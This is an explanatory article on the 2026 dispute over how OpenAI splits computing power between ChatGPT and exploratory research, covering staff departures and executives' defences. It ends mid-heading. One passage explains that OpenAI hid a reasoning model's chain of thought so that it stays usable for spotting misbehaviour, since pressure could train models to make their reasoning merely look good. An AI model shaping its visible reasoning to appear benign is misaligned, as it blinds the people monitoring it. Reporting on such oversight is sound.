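# The 2026 dispute over how OpenAI divides computing power between ChatGPT and exploratory research

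## What was reported in February 2026, and how OpenAI hands out computing power

On 3 February 2026 the Financial Times, citing ten unnamed current and former employees, reported that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to the large language models behind its chatbot, ChatGPT. A large language model, or LLM, is trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and to reason. The newspaper linked the change to the departures of Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research; Andrea Vallone, who led research on model policy; and Tom Cunningham, an economist. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the account in the same article, which The Irish Times also ran as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*.

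OpenAI has more research ideas than chips to test them on, so it has to choose among them. Neither side denies this, but they disagree about which ideas should go without chips.

### Compute, and why it runs short

"Compute" means the processing capacity of AI chips. People measure it in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), calculations performed or money spent. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which suit AI because they do a great many simple calculations at once.

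OpenAI needs compute for inference, final training runs and experiments. Inference means running a finished model to answer users. A final training run produces the model that a company releases. Experiments, such as trying a new training method on a small model or comparing two datasets, may lead up to a final run or be unrelated to one. R&D compute is all compute not used to serve users. It includes final training runs, experiments, unreleased models and synthetic data, which is material that models generate for other models to learn from.

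Exploratory research means work on ideas outside the company's main plan, with uncertain and distant results. The newspaper's sources thought this work was losing out. A team that tests whether cleaner data would improve the next ChatGPT model is running an experiment, but not an exploratory one, because it is working on the main plan.

All these uses compete for the same chip time. A chip can do only so many calculations per second, and those it uses to answer someone's question can't also train an experimental model. Unused chip time can't be saved for later, but a company can switch chips between jobs. Anthropic, the rival lab that makes the Claude models, uses Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips interchangeably for several purposes, including model development, according to Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Switching makes the competition between uses more direct,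 since a busy week for the product can leave less computing power for research.

An invented example shows how much this can reduce the compute left for experiments. A company with 100 chips has 2,400 chip-hours a day. If inference for users takes 1,400 and a final training run takes 800, 200 are left for experiments. If inference then grows by 100 chip-hours, or about 7 per cent, the experiments lose half their compute unless the company slows the training run.

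Training runs use very large blocks of chips. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, told the newsletter Stratechery in September 2026 that the company had trained its model Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the first time it had used so many. The Chinese site Wallstreetcn published a summary of his remarks by 卜, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”*.

Buying more chips has not ended the shortage. Fortune (2025) reported that in late 2024, just after raising $6.6 billion, OpenAI complained that it was struggling to find enough computing power for ChatGPT's growing audience. By April 2026 the company had far more users, and Brockman said in Big Technology's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the "amount of pain" in deciding how to allocate compute rises over time. Two months later, in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, he said that perhaps 10 to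 20 million people were using AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, while about a billion were using ChatGPT, most of whom had not yet received the more demanding agent features. He concluded that the world would not have enough compute to meet demand. Brockman has an interest in saying so, since OpenAI was raising and spending money on that premise. But other labs also have to plan far ahead. According to Sozai's summary, Anthropic's planners have to order capacity long before they know how much they will need, and the subject takes up 30 to 40 per cent of the finance chief's time.

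Staff time tends to go to projects that have compute. A researcher without chips can write code and read papers but cannot find out whether a new training method works. A very small run may not settle the matter, because a method that helps a small model can fail on a large one. One complaint in the Financial Times was that some grants of compute were too small to validate the research. Researchers in that position either join a project that has chips or leave. Managers also connect staffing with compute. In a June 2026 interview, published as Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Chen said that each round of compute allocation is also an occasion to ask whether the company is putting its people in the highest-priority areas.

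### From application to allocation

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI researchers who want to start a project have to apply to top executives for compute credits (an allowance of computing power) and for access to the technology the project needs. It added that other large technology companies work the same way.

The executives then have to weigh the project against all the others. Chen described the process in an interview on 1 December 2025, Core Memory Podcast's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Every one to two months, he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one as well as they can, and rank them. The company had thousands of employees at the time, about 500 of them in research. That is fewer than two researchers per project on average, but team sizes vary widely because the list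 includes both flagship models and small experiments.

Chen and Pachocki also use the ranking to tell staff what matters. Chen said that people need to hear the core priorities stated explicitly and see them in how the two men allocate compute. He said that telling a team OpenAI cannot fund its project for now is one of the hardest parts of the job. Work outside the priorities can exist, he said, but it has to come "clearly number two". He also spoke with some amusement of researchers who try to get GPUs through "backroom deals" instead of waiting for the spreadsheet.

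Pachocki gave some of his criteria for ranking projects in April 2026, in Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026). He looks at the experimental evidence and at whether the team measured its results rigorously. Then he asks whether anyone understands why the method works, whether it will keep working at larger scale, and whether OpenAI could build on it later or it is a one-off. A method can therefore produce a good result and still rank low. The scale criterion matters most for the dispute, because an unfamiliar idea will usually have less evidence that it works at scale than an extension of something OpenAI already runs at full size. Pachocki did not draw that conclusion, but it seems to follow from his criteria.

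He also described a rule that limits the ranking. OpenAI had started explicitly reserving a large part of its compute in advance for the most scalable methods, which he and his colleagues believe do most to raise the models' general intelligence. Pachocki admitted that this is not always the most efficient use of the chips, because a little of that compute could speed up many other projects. But he worried that without the rule, the company might spread its compute over many interesting projects and never do the important ones.

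By June 2026 OpenAI was trying "more directive" allocation, Chen told Latent Space. Each research organisation now tied three to five big bets into the main roadmap, and those bets received large blocks of compute. Managers also got more discretion, through flexible pools that they could give to projects they believed in or use to adjust the prescribed amounts. Chen named three broad areas of work: pre-training, which gives a model its general knowledge; reinforcement learning, which teaches it through trial and reward to reason with that knowledge; and alignment and post-training, which shape how it behaves. If each area has one organisation, there are nine to fifteen main bets in total. Researchers outside those bets can still influence the roadmap, according to Chen, who said that researchers with hard evidence had changed it from below.

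Pachocki spoke two months after the Financial Times article and Chen four months after it, so their remarks describe the spring and summer of 2026, while the ten employees were describing an earlier period. The public descriptions of the process are still fairly consistent. Chen and the anonymous staff agree that a few executives decide, that they refuse some requests, and that the most central projects come first. They disagree about which projects are treated as central, and OpenAI publishes no breakdown of its computing power that would let an outsider check.

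An older case shows how much these periodic rounds can matter. OpenAI once promised 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to its Superalignment team, which was to study how to control AI systems more capable than people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that share and got far less through the regular compute budget, which OpenAI then reassessed every quarter. This case concerns safety research and predates the present dispute by nearly two years, but it suggests that a public commitment to a line of research is weak evidence of how much compute that research received.

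### Who chooses between research and products

Chen and Pachocki divide computing power among research projects. There is less reporting on who decides how much goes to research overall and how much to products.

OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) named Chen, who joined the company in 2018 after several years as a Wall Street trader, as one of three leaders given wider responsibilities in March 2025. Evans's *How will OpenAI compete?* opens with a 2026 remark by Fidji Simo, his counterpart on the product side, that Pachocki and Chen set the long-run direction of research, and that a researcher who has found something impressive then asks her how the products might use it. In that account, product decisions follow from research. But Simo also told staff that year that Chen and Sam Altman, the chief executive, were reassessing which areas to favour and which to scale back, according to CTech,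 which cited the Wall Street Journal. Altman's involvement in that reassessment, and his behaviour in December 2025, make him the most likely person to settle the division between research and products. No formal rule or fixed ratio for that division is publicly known.

Descriptions of OpenAI's leadership from early 2026 are now partly out of date. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Simo left in July 2026 after a medical leave but stayed on as an adviser, and that Brockman became more involved at every level of the company. Brockman told journalists that month that he had spent the previous year on compute and on getting models built, and had since turned to the wider business of selling what compute makes possible.

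### The "code red" of December 2025

The Financial Times article came nine weeks after Altman declared a "code red" emergency at OpenAI. In November 2025 Google had released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude was getting better at writing code. Gemini's monthly users rose from 450 million in July to 650 million in October, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Declares ‘Code Red’ as Rivals Surge Ahead in the AI Race*. ChatGPT was still well ahead, with more than 800 million users a week. Google had declared its own "code red" over ChatGPT three years earlier (Goldman, 2025).

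On Monday 1 December, Altman sent a company-wide memo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed it through people familiar with the matter, one of whom said he had called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. Code red was the highest level on OpenAI's internal urgency scale, which began at yellow, and the company had already declared a code orange over ChatGPT's quality, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. The memo shifted staff and attention to the everyday experience of using ChatGPT. Altman wanted it to be faster, more reliable, better at adapting to each user and able to answer a wider range of questions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI’s ‘code red’ forces slowdown in health AI agents*, which cited the Journal's report. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red'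 for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) added image generation to the list.

To make room, Altman postponed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. The Associated Press (2025) gave the same list, also from the Journal. These were products, and Fortune pointed out that several were supposed to bring in money. The postponements alone therefore provide little evidence about exploratory research.

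Sora, OpenAI's video generator, is a harder case because it was both a product and a line of research outside language models. Altman told teams to pause side projects, including Sora, for eight weeks, according to AIChief's *Sam Altman pauses OpenAI projects to strengthen ChatGPT* (2025), a short summary of another Journal report. If the eight weeks ran from the date of the memo, they ended on 26 January 2026, eight days before the Financial Times published. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* gave a more dramatic version of the Journal's reporting, suggesting that OpenAI "may have to pause" its pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across all intellectual work. The projects known to have been postponed fall far short of that.

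OpenAI's managers presented the episode as a matter of discipline. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*, reported the following week that Lightcap, then the chief operating officer, had said it would force the company to focus. Chen's position was more awkward because, in a Core Memory interview released the same day as the memo, he warned against getting caught up in the competition. He said an incremental update might put a lab ahead for only a few weeks or months. He had recorded the interview a few days after the release of Gemini 3.

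At the pace Chen described, he and Pachocki would have ranked the projects at least once between the memo and the Financial Times article, so the emergency could have affected which requests for compute succeeded. But it cannot explain everything the employees described, because one of them said OpenAI had been winding down projects unrelated to language models over the past year. By that account, the change began well before December.

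## The case that exploratory research was starved

Most of the evidence for the critics' case comes from anonymous sources. Of the three departing staff the Financial Times named, only Tworek has publicly criticised OpenAI's choice of which research to support. The most specific claims about his requests for compute come from people close to him.

### What the unnamed staff described

Multiple people close to OpenAI told the newspaper that, in the months before February 2026, executives often refused compute credits to researchers who did not work on language models. Others received too few to test their ideas. Nobody gave a count, so "often" could mean a third of requests or nearly all of them.

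One former senior employee said there was some willingness in theory to support other research, but that getting resources for it was very hard. "You always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets," the employee said in the version The Irish Times ran. Several people described a reorganisation of teams around the chatbot, and one said OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models.

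Another person, familiar with OpenAI's research ambitions, described the strategy more generously. The person said OpenAI was treating language models as an engineering problem, adding compute and data and improving the algorithms, and was getting "really big gains". But "blue-sky research" had become hard, the person said, and life outside the central teams was "increasingly political". This is probably the strongest version of the case, because the person grants that the main plan works. On this view, OpenAI can do very well with language models while losing the ability to find whatever comes after them.

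The teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E reportedly felt neglected because their projects seemed less relevant to ChatGPT. Altman reportedly ordered an eight-week pause on Sora in December 2025, which supports the Sora team's complaint. The DALL-E team's complaint is harder to interpret because Altman's memo that month listed image generation among the things to improve. OpenAI had moved ChatGPT's image generation from DALL-E to its GPT-4o model in March 2025, so the DALL-E team may have lost resources while image generation inside ChatGPT gained them.

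Another problem is that most of these complaints are about work outside language models, which is a different category from exploratory research. By late 2025 Sora was a released product, so a request for more chips to improve it was closer to a request for expansion than to a request for speculative research. An unusual new way of training a language model, on the other hand, would be exploratory. OpenAI could have cut its video work heavily and left its exploratory research alone, or done the opposite. The remark about blue-sky research and Tworek's story, however, bear directly on exploratory work.

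### Jerry Tworek and the reasoning models

Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about thirty employees, according to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026). He worked on GPT-4, ChatGPT and the company's first coding models, then ran its reasoning models team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. Reasoning models are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through intermediate steps before answering. Tworek was in the core group behind OpenAI's first two important ones, o1 and o3.

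The history of those models is good evidence for the critics. In an August 2026 interview, Tworek recalled Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, telling an all-hands meeting in early 2019 that the way to artificial general intelligence was to train a huge generative model on all the data the company could get and then apply reinforcement learning. He said that when GPT-3 began training, his own first thought was how to use it for reinforcement learning. The Chinese site Wallstreetcn covered the interview in an article by 许, *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*.

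The second half of Sutskever's plan took years. Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek* (2026), a summary of his Core Memory interview, describes a few believers working on it while everyone else bet on larger pre-training runs. Even o1, which OpenAI released in 2024, was mostly good at puzzles. Tworek thinks the reasoning models became really useful only with o3, which could use tools, according to Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026). If executives had ranked the early work by its value to an existing product, they might well have dropped it.

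However, they kept it. In the August interview, Tworek credited the breakthrough to years of groundwork and to leaders who committed compute decisively at key moments. One of the leaders he named was Pachocki, the executive he later fell out with.

By the time he left, Tworek wanted to work on continual learning (the Financial Times calls it "continuous learning"), which means learning from new data over time while keeping what was learned before. People close to him told the newspaper that he had asked for more computing power and staff, that the leadership had turned him down, and that this had ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. People familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's specific scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing architecture, built around language models, was more promising. The amount of compute Tworek asked for and his plans for it are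 not public.

He announced his departure on 5 January 2026. According to TechBriefly, he wrote in an internal memo, which he also shared on X, that he was leaving to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". He has since founded a start-up, Core Automation.

### His own account

Tworek gave his first public interview, to the Core Memory podcast, eight days after he left. He did not present his exit as bitter. When OpenAI was small, he could move between research directions, but as it grew to thousands of people the work became more structured and specialised. According to Core Memory, he said he had found it hard to keep doing high-risk, pioneering work as the company became more conservative, and that all the large AI companies had become conservative.

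The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* gives the fullest report of his reasons. He thinks the pressure to have the best model leaves less room for risk. He also cited the organisation chart. Once every team has a defined area, a project that crosses several areas has no obvious team to run it, so the company's structure ends up determining which research is possible.

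Pay was also a factor. Tworek called salaries in the field "pretty crazy these days" and said that researchers with so much to lose avoid bets that might get them fired. According to Stellar Moments' summary, they fear even a single bad performance review. Cautious researchers would never submit risky requests, even if executives approved every request they received, so a list of refusals would understate the problem. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had reportedly dropped a holding period on new employees' shares, which might help by giving them less to lose when they take a risk.

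Neither Core Memory's description of the episode nor The Decoder's report mentions a refused request or a quarrel with Pachocki. Tworek's public testimony is about incentives and structure. The story of the stand-off comes from other people, and it is more specific but harder for readers to check.

The two accounts also suggest different causes. Tworek blames competition, organisation and pay. In the anonymous account, Pachocki judged one approach less promising than the one OpenAI already had. A chief scientist at a laboratory with no chatbot and no investors could have made the same judgement. Both accounts may be true, since commercial pressure can make an executive less patient with an approach he already doubts. But the best-documented refusal in the dispute looks at least partly like a scientific disagreement, which fits poorly with the claim that ChatGPT crowded out research.

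Some of Tworek's comments support OpenAI's position. According to Stellar Moments, he said on the Unsupervised Learning podcast in January 2026 that Anthropic succeeded with coding models because of its focus, which he thinks accounts for nearly all of who wins and loses in the industry. He also thought companies were very bad at doing several hard things at once. He said OpenAI had neglected coding while it concentrated on its consumer product. That criticizes putting ChatGPT first, but a company that followed his advice to focus would fund fewer kinds of work.

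Tworek once expected that scaling up reinforcement learning, his own method, would lead directly to artificial general intelligence. He now thinks that continual learning and the ability to perceive more than text are also needed, The Decoder reported. This change explains why he wanted to work on something new. It also shows that a researcher with an outstanding record can misjudge how far a method will go, which is a reason for some doubt about both Tworek's confidence in the new approach and Pachocki's confidence in the old one.

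### Why a small grant can be useless

Tworek suspects that continual learning remains unsolved partly because it needs research at a scale only a few laboratories can afford. In the same interview he compared the cost of machine-learning experiments with that of Hollywood films. If he is right, a small grant for such work may achieve very little.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a model's error falls as the compute C used to train it increases. (The units are arbitrary.) The error is 3.0·C^-0.05 with the standard method and 3.3·C^-0.06 with a new one. The new method's error is 10 per cent higher at C = 1, but it falls slightly faster as compute increases.

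| Compute C | Error, standard method | Error, new method | New method compared with standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.50 | 5.0% worse |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 2.18 | 2.7% worse |
| 13,800 | 1.86 | 1.86 | about equal |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 4.2% better |

The two methods perform equally when C^0.01 equals 1.1, which happens when C is 1.1 to the power of 100, or roughly 13,800. A researcher with a compute grant of 1,000 would have to report that the new method performed worse. Reaching a tie would take nearly fourteen times as much compute, and showing a clear win would take even more.

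A careful researcher could partly solve this problem by running the comparison at both 100 and 1,000 and pointing out that the gap had nearly halved. Extending that trend would give the right crossover point if the measurements were perfect, but training runs vary by chance, and small errors change the projection greatly. If the measured gap at 1,000 were one percentage point too large, the projected crossover would move from 13,800 to about 500,000. If it were one point too small, the crossover would fall to about 3,200. An executive would have some reason to distrust such an uncertain projection.

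The example also supports the executives' case. A third method might have an error of 3.08·C^-0.05. At C = 1,000 its error is 2.18, the same as the promising method's, but it improves at the same rate as the standard method and so never catches up with it. One run at that size cannot distinguish the third method from the promising one, so an executive who rejected both would be rejecting a good idea on the same evidence as a bad one.

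Under Pachocki's scale criterion, the backers of a new method therefore need a lot of compute to produce the evidence that would justify giving them a lot of compute.

The employees complained both that executives refused requests and that the grants were too small, but larger grants mean more refusals unless the total set aside for exploratory work goes up. With 13,800 units to hand out, executives could give thirteen researchers 1,000 each and learn little about any method that works only at scale, or give one researcher the whole amount and refuse the other twelve. The critics need to show that this total was too small, and none of the staff whom the newspaper quoted put a figure on it.

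### Two exits over other matters

The known reasons for the other two departures, those of Andrea Vallone and Tom Cunningham, had little to do with chips.

Vallone spent three years at OpenAI and built its model policy research team. In a LinkedIn post that The Verge quoted, she wrote that she had spent the past year leading research on how a model should respond to signs of emotional over-reliance or early mental distress, a question with "almost no established precedents". In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people.

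News came out in November that Vallone would leave at the end of the year, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* treated her departure as part of a wider loss of staff from this work. She joined Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with her exit told the Financial Times that her mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT had been "impossible". Vallone did not respond to the newspaper.

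"Impossible" could mean that the problem has no good solution, that she had too little say over the product, or that she had too few people and chips. Only the last would match the complaint about resources. There is some evidence that safety researchers lacked influence. According to an account on the MIT Media Lab's website, OpenAI's safety researchers thought of nudging people in very long ChatGPT sessions to take a break, but were unsure how hard to press the product team. The idea made no progress for months. Three employees said that some colleagues considered the study behind it too small and not rigorously designed.

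Vallone's research was about ChatGPT, so it would be odd if a shift of resources towards ChatGPT had starved that research. OpenAI was also working on the problem while she was there. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the company had consulted more than 170 mental health experts and reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent. The work continued after she left. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from late February, announced a trusted-contact feature for adult users. New features are weak evidence that the underlying research continued at the same level, but they make simple neglect less likely.

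Cunningham left in September 2025, more than two months before the code red. He had grown frustrated with limits on what the economic research team could publish, and in a farewell message he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which drew on Wired's reporting. Four people told Wired that at least two members of the team had quit over the problem, as Landymore recounted in *Closed Book*.

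Cunningham, who now works at the AI evaluation group METR, co-wrote research on how people use ChatGPT while he was at OpenAI, according to his METR staff page, *Tom Cunningham*. A study like that needs usage data and permission to publish far more than it needs chips. The complaint is also an old one at OpenAI. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Miles Brundage listed freedom to publish and greater independence among his reasons for leaving in 2024, though he still called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work.

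Of the three departures in 2025 and 2026, only Tworek's is evidence of a shortage of compute for exploratory research. A critic could argue that commercial pressure lay behind all three, because it affected which research OpenAI funded, what it published and how much weight it gave to users' safety. That may be right, but it is a broader charge. Even a full breakdown of OpenAI's computing power would not show whether Cunningham's team was free to publish.

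### Who leaves, and who talks to reporters

People who leave a company are more likely than those who stay to have lost an argument there, and people who talk to a reporter about a problem usually believe it exists. If one in twenty of OpenAI's roughly 500 research staff believed that executives had treated their work unfairly, that would be 25 people, more than enough to supply the article's ten sources. It is also possible that most of the staff shared the ten sources' view. The article does not say how many of the ten still worked at OpenAI or how many had asked for compute themselves.

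Researchers were also joining OpenAI. Eleven days after Tworek's announcement, Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported that three founding members of Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, were going back to OpenAI. They knew the company from the inside and chose to return. But Thinking Machines was losing a number of key people that week, so they may have returned more because of trouble there than because of how OpenAI treats unusual ideas.

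Selection can also hide complaints. A researcher who needs Chen and Pachocki to approve the next project has a good reason to keep quiet, and Tworek's point about pay applies to speaking out as much as to choosing risky research. So most of the staff's silence is weak evidence that they are content. The people whose requests failed are the most likely to know how executives handled those requests, even if they are poor judges of whether the decision was right. Tworek said that departures are sometimes a symptom of deeper problems, but he was vague when Core Memory's hosts asked what OpenAI's problems were.

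To show that the executives chose badly, the critics would need evidence that the refused projects were, taken together, worth more than the ones that got the chips. Refusals alone are not enough evidence, because chips were scarce and the executives would have had to turn down good ideas under any system, including some that would have worked.

They could also try to show that executives had stopped judging projects on their merits. The remark that life outside the central teams had become "increasingly political" hints at this. It would be a more serious charge than any number of refusals, because executives who rank projects by who is asking will miss good ideas even when they have plenty of chips. But the remark comes from one unnamed person, and the article gives no example of a project that lost out for that reason.

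## OpenAI's case that long-term research still comes first

In a reply to the Financial Times that The Irish Times also carried, Chen said long-term, foundational research "remains central to OpenAI" and still accounts for the majority of its compute and investment. He said the company has hundreds of "bottom-up" projects, started by researchers rather than their managers, on questions beyond any single product. He also said that releasing models to the public strengthens the science by speeding up feedback, and that OpenAI has never been more confident in its roadmap towards an automated researcher, an AI system that would carry out research projects largely on its own.

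"Central" is the hardest of these claims to test, because it implies that research sometimes wins when it conflicts with a product, and outsiders rarely see such conflicts. One conflict that became public involved o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI hid the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, from users. Pachocki (2026) explained in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI wanted to keep reading that text for signs of misbehaviour. Showing it to users would have created pressure to train the model to make its reasoning look good, which would have made the text unreliable as evidence. A long-term research need therefore shaped a product, but the decision did not involve reallocating chips. Pachocki also acknowledged a secondary commercial motive, which was to stop others from training their own models on the text.

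### A majority of what?

Chen's claim about compute depends on what "foundational" covers, and he did not define it. Suppose OpenAI had 100 chips and used 45 for inference, 15 for final training runs, 30 for experiments that improve its main language models and 10 for exploratory research. (The numbers are invented.)

| What "foundational research" covers | Chips | A majority of all compute? | More than final training runs? |
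|---|---|---|---|
| All R&D compute | 55 | Yes | Includes them |
| All experiments, without final training runs | 40 | No | Yes |
| Exploratory research only | 10 | No | No |

Given these numbers, Chen is right only if foundational research means everything except serving users. Pachocki's essay gives that reading some support, since it describes OpenAI's large training runs as fundamentally experiments, with results that sometimes surprise the people who run them. Still, few readers would take "long-term, foundational research" to include the run that produces the next ChatGPT model, and the ten employees were not complaining about a lack of such runs.

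Outsiders can partly check the broad reading but not the narrower ones, because estimates of OpenAI's spending include the cost of serving users. Chen also grouped compute and investment together. If investment includes salaries, research could take most of the money without using most of the chips.

The line between research and serving users is getting harder to draw. Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data centre team, was asked at an event how the company divides compute between training models and running them. "Let's stop talking about training versus inference," he replied, according to The Information, a technology news site. Ideally, he said, the models are constantly running, producing answers and training on the results. If one calculation can both serve a user and produce training material, OpenAI has to choose how to count it, and that choice could determine which use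 appears to get most of the compute.

Chen had made a related claim in the December 2025 interview with Core Memory Podcast, saying that exploration gets more compute than "training the actual artifact" and that most people might be surprised to hear it. He said this before Altman's code red memo and more than two months before the Financial Times article, so he had no accusation to answer, which counts in his favour.

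But the December claim is weaker than the February one because it compares exploration only with final training runs and leaves out inference. In the invented example, it is true if exploration means all experiments (40 chips against 15 for final training runs) but false if it means exploratory research in the strict sense (10 against 15). Chen described the aim as finding the "next paradigm", which suggests the strict sense. About ten minutes later, he said that OpenAI had spent the past half year "supercharging" its pre-training, the oldest part of the main plan. If he counted the experiments behind that work as exploration, his claim is easy to believe but does little to answer the critics.

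### Hundreds of projects, and feedback from users

The number of projects is the best-supported part of the reply, since Chen had mentioned a list of about 300 in December while explaining how he ranks them. But it indicates very little about how OpenAI divides its compute. If 15 of the 300 used 90 per cent of the chips, the other 285 would average about 0.035 per cent each, and OpenAI would still have hundreds of projects. "Beyond any single product" is also an easy test to meet, because a training method that improves both ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, would pass.

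Chen told Latent Space in June 2026 that researchers had changed the roadmap from the bottom up, but he gave no examples in that answer. A dated list of such changes would support his case better than any total, and OpenAI could probably publish the older ones without revealing much.

The remark about deployment is true only if what OpenAI learns from users changes what its researchers do next. Chen explained in June how that might work. Models now get near-perfect scores on many standard tests, and a lab can raise its scores by training on material that closely resembles the tests, a habit he called "benchmaxing". Ordinary use gives researchers another measure, because when people use a model for mathematics or software, OpenAI can see where it fails and how long a task it can manage.

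This is plausible, although outsiders see only the improved models and can't trace an improvement back to a complaint. But this kind of feedback covers only methods that are already in a product, so users can tell OpenAI a lot about how its reasoning models fail but nothing about a learning method that nobody has built at a usable size. The better the feedback works, the more it favours research on the models OpenAI already sells.

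### The bet on reasoning

Chen's best evidence is OpenAI's 2023 decision to bet on getting language models to reason. In the December interview, he said the bet was "very unpopular" at the time. Pre-training and the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant were both working well. He told Latent Space that even people inside OpenAI asked, "Why do something when you have a machine that works?" He credited Pachocki, Sutskever and others with the conviction to go ahead, and said it then took a lot of steering to bring the whole company round.

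Pachocki writes in his essay that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced the first results that made him confident OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to come to terms with the prospect of machines meaningfully smarter than themselves.

ChatGPT was then about half a year old and growing very fast, yet OpenAI kept funding research that would not reach the public until 2024. If a popular product always took resources from research at OpenAI, it should have done so then. The research succeeded, and other labs now build reasoning models too. Outsiders can check that outcome, but not how OpenAI divides its compute. Even Tworek gives OpenAI's leaders credit for backing the work.

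Reasoning models are a limited precedent, however. They are language models that start from the same pre-training and run on the same systems, so the research was exploratory but did not conflict with the main plan. It also had supporters near the top of the company, which makes it poor evidence about ideas that only a junior researcher believes in. Finally, it is only one success, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which other requests for chips the company turned down in 2023 or whether any of those ideas would have worked.

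Chen concluded from this that a lab that finds the next paradigm understands the ideas around it before anyone else does, which he said is worth far more than a few weeks' lead over a competitor. He made a similar argument about money, saying that getting lost in driving up the bottom line is a trap because profits will come easily to a company that does the best research. These remarks are better evidence of what he wants OpenAI to be than of how it behaves when a rival is ahead. Altman created a test of that behavior on the day the interview came out.

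### Chips set aside in advance

OpenAI's fullest explanation of why good projects go without compute came from Pachocki, who told Unsupervised Learning that the company reserves compute for the most scalable methods. Chiang, in *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, wrote that the reserve goes to the "core product line", but even in the rough transcript that Chiang prints, Pachocki spoke of methods that raise the models' general intelligence, not of products. The difference matters because the dispute is about whether products crowd out research.

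A manager might want such a rule because trades that each look good can together ruin a large experiment. Suppose the experiment needs 60 chips for ten weeks and is useless with half that. In any given week, moving one chip to a small project slows the large experiment by less than 2 per cent and might double the speed of the small one. But if forty good projects each take a chip, the large experiment is left with 20 and fails. A reserve prevents this by fixing the allocation before anyone can argue for an exception, though Pachocki conceded that it will look wasteful in almost any single week.

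A new method could pass Pachocki's test of scale, because the test depends on what he and his colleagues expect. Chen told Latent Space that each research organisation looks for new bets with different or "more aggressive" scaling properties, as well as ways to scale up the main line. In principle, then, OpenAI is looking for unfamiliar methods that gain unusually fast from extra compute.

It can take years to find grounds for those expectations, as it did with the reasoning models. Sutskever described the plan to staff in early 2019, according to Tworek, and the results that persuaded Pachocki came in mid-2023. For most of those four years, an executive who asked "do we expect this to scale?" could have had only a hopeful answer. The project continued because senior people believed in the idea before there was evidence for it. OpenAI's best example of long-term research might therefore have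 ranked low on Pachocki's own criteria for much of that time.

OpenAI's defence and the critics' complaint could describe the same events. If Pachocki and Chen applied the rule honestly and never thought about ChatGPT's revenue, they would fund the large language-model experiments first. The remaining computing power would go to a long list of other projects, many of which would get nothing or too little to prove anything. The central teams would do well, while people outside them would feel like second-class citizens, which is roughly what Chen's own "clearly number two" implies. This could account for all of the refusals that the ten employees described, as well as Chen's majority.

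The damage the rule does depends on how much R&D compute is outside the reserve. If 40 per cent is, researchers working on a method like reasoning would have a fair chance of producing the evidence needed to justify it, but with only 5 per cent they would need the support of someone powerful. Pachocki said only that the reserved part is large.

His essay also shows that the narrowing began long before ChatGPT. Around 2017, he wrote, OpenAI saw that several of its projects kept improving as they got more compute, so it sought much more and "increasingly oriented our research around a small number of very scalable directions". He believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier, and he thinks labs discover most new algorithms in the course of scaling up. If he is right, the critics have misidentified the cause, because OpenAI would have concentrated its research even without a chatbot.

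But a policy from 2017 can't by itself explain why staff noticed a change in 2025, unless OpenAI had begun to apply it more strictly. According to a footnote, the projects that taught OpenAI to scale were in self-play (systems that learn by competing against copies of themselves), robotics and language, and Pachocki says the language work was the most notable "in retrospect". This is awkward for OpenAI because it found its current focus partly by trying several very different directions in 2017.

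### Why short-term quality now counts as research

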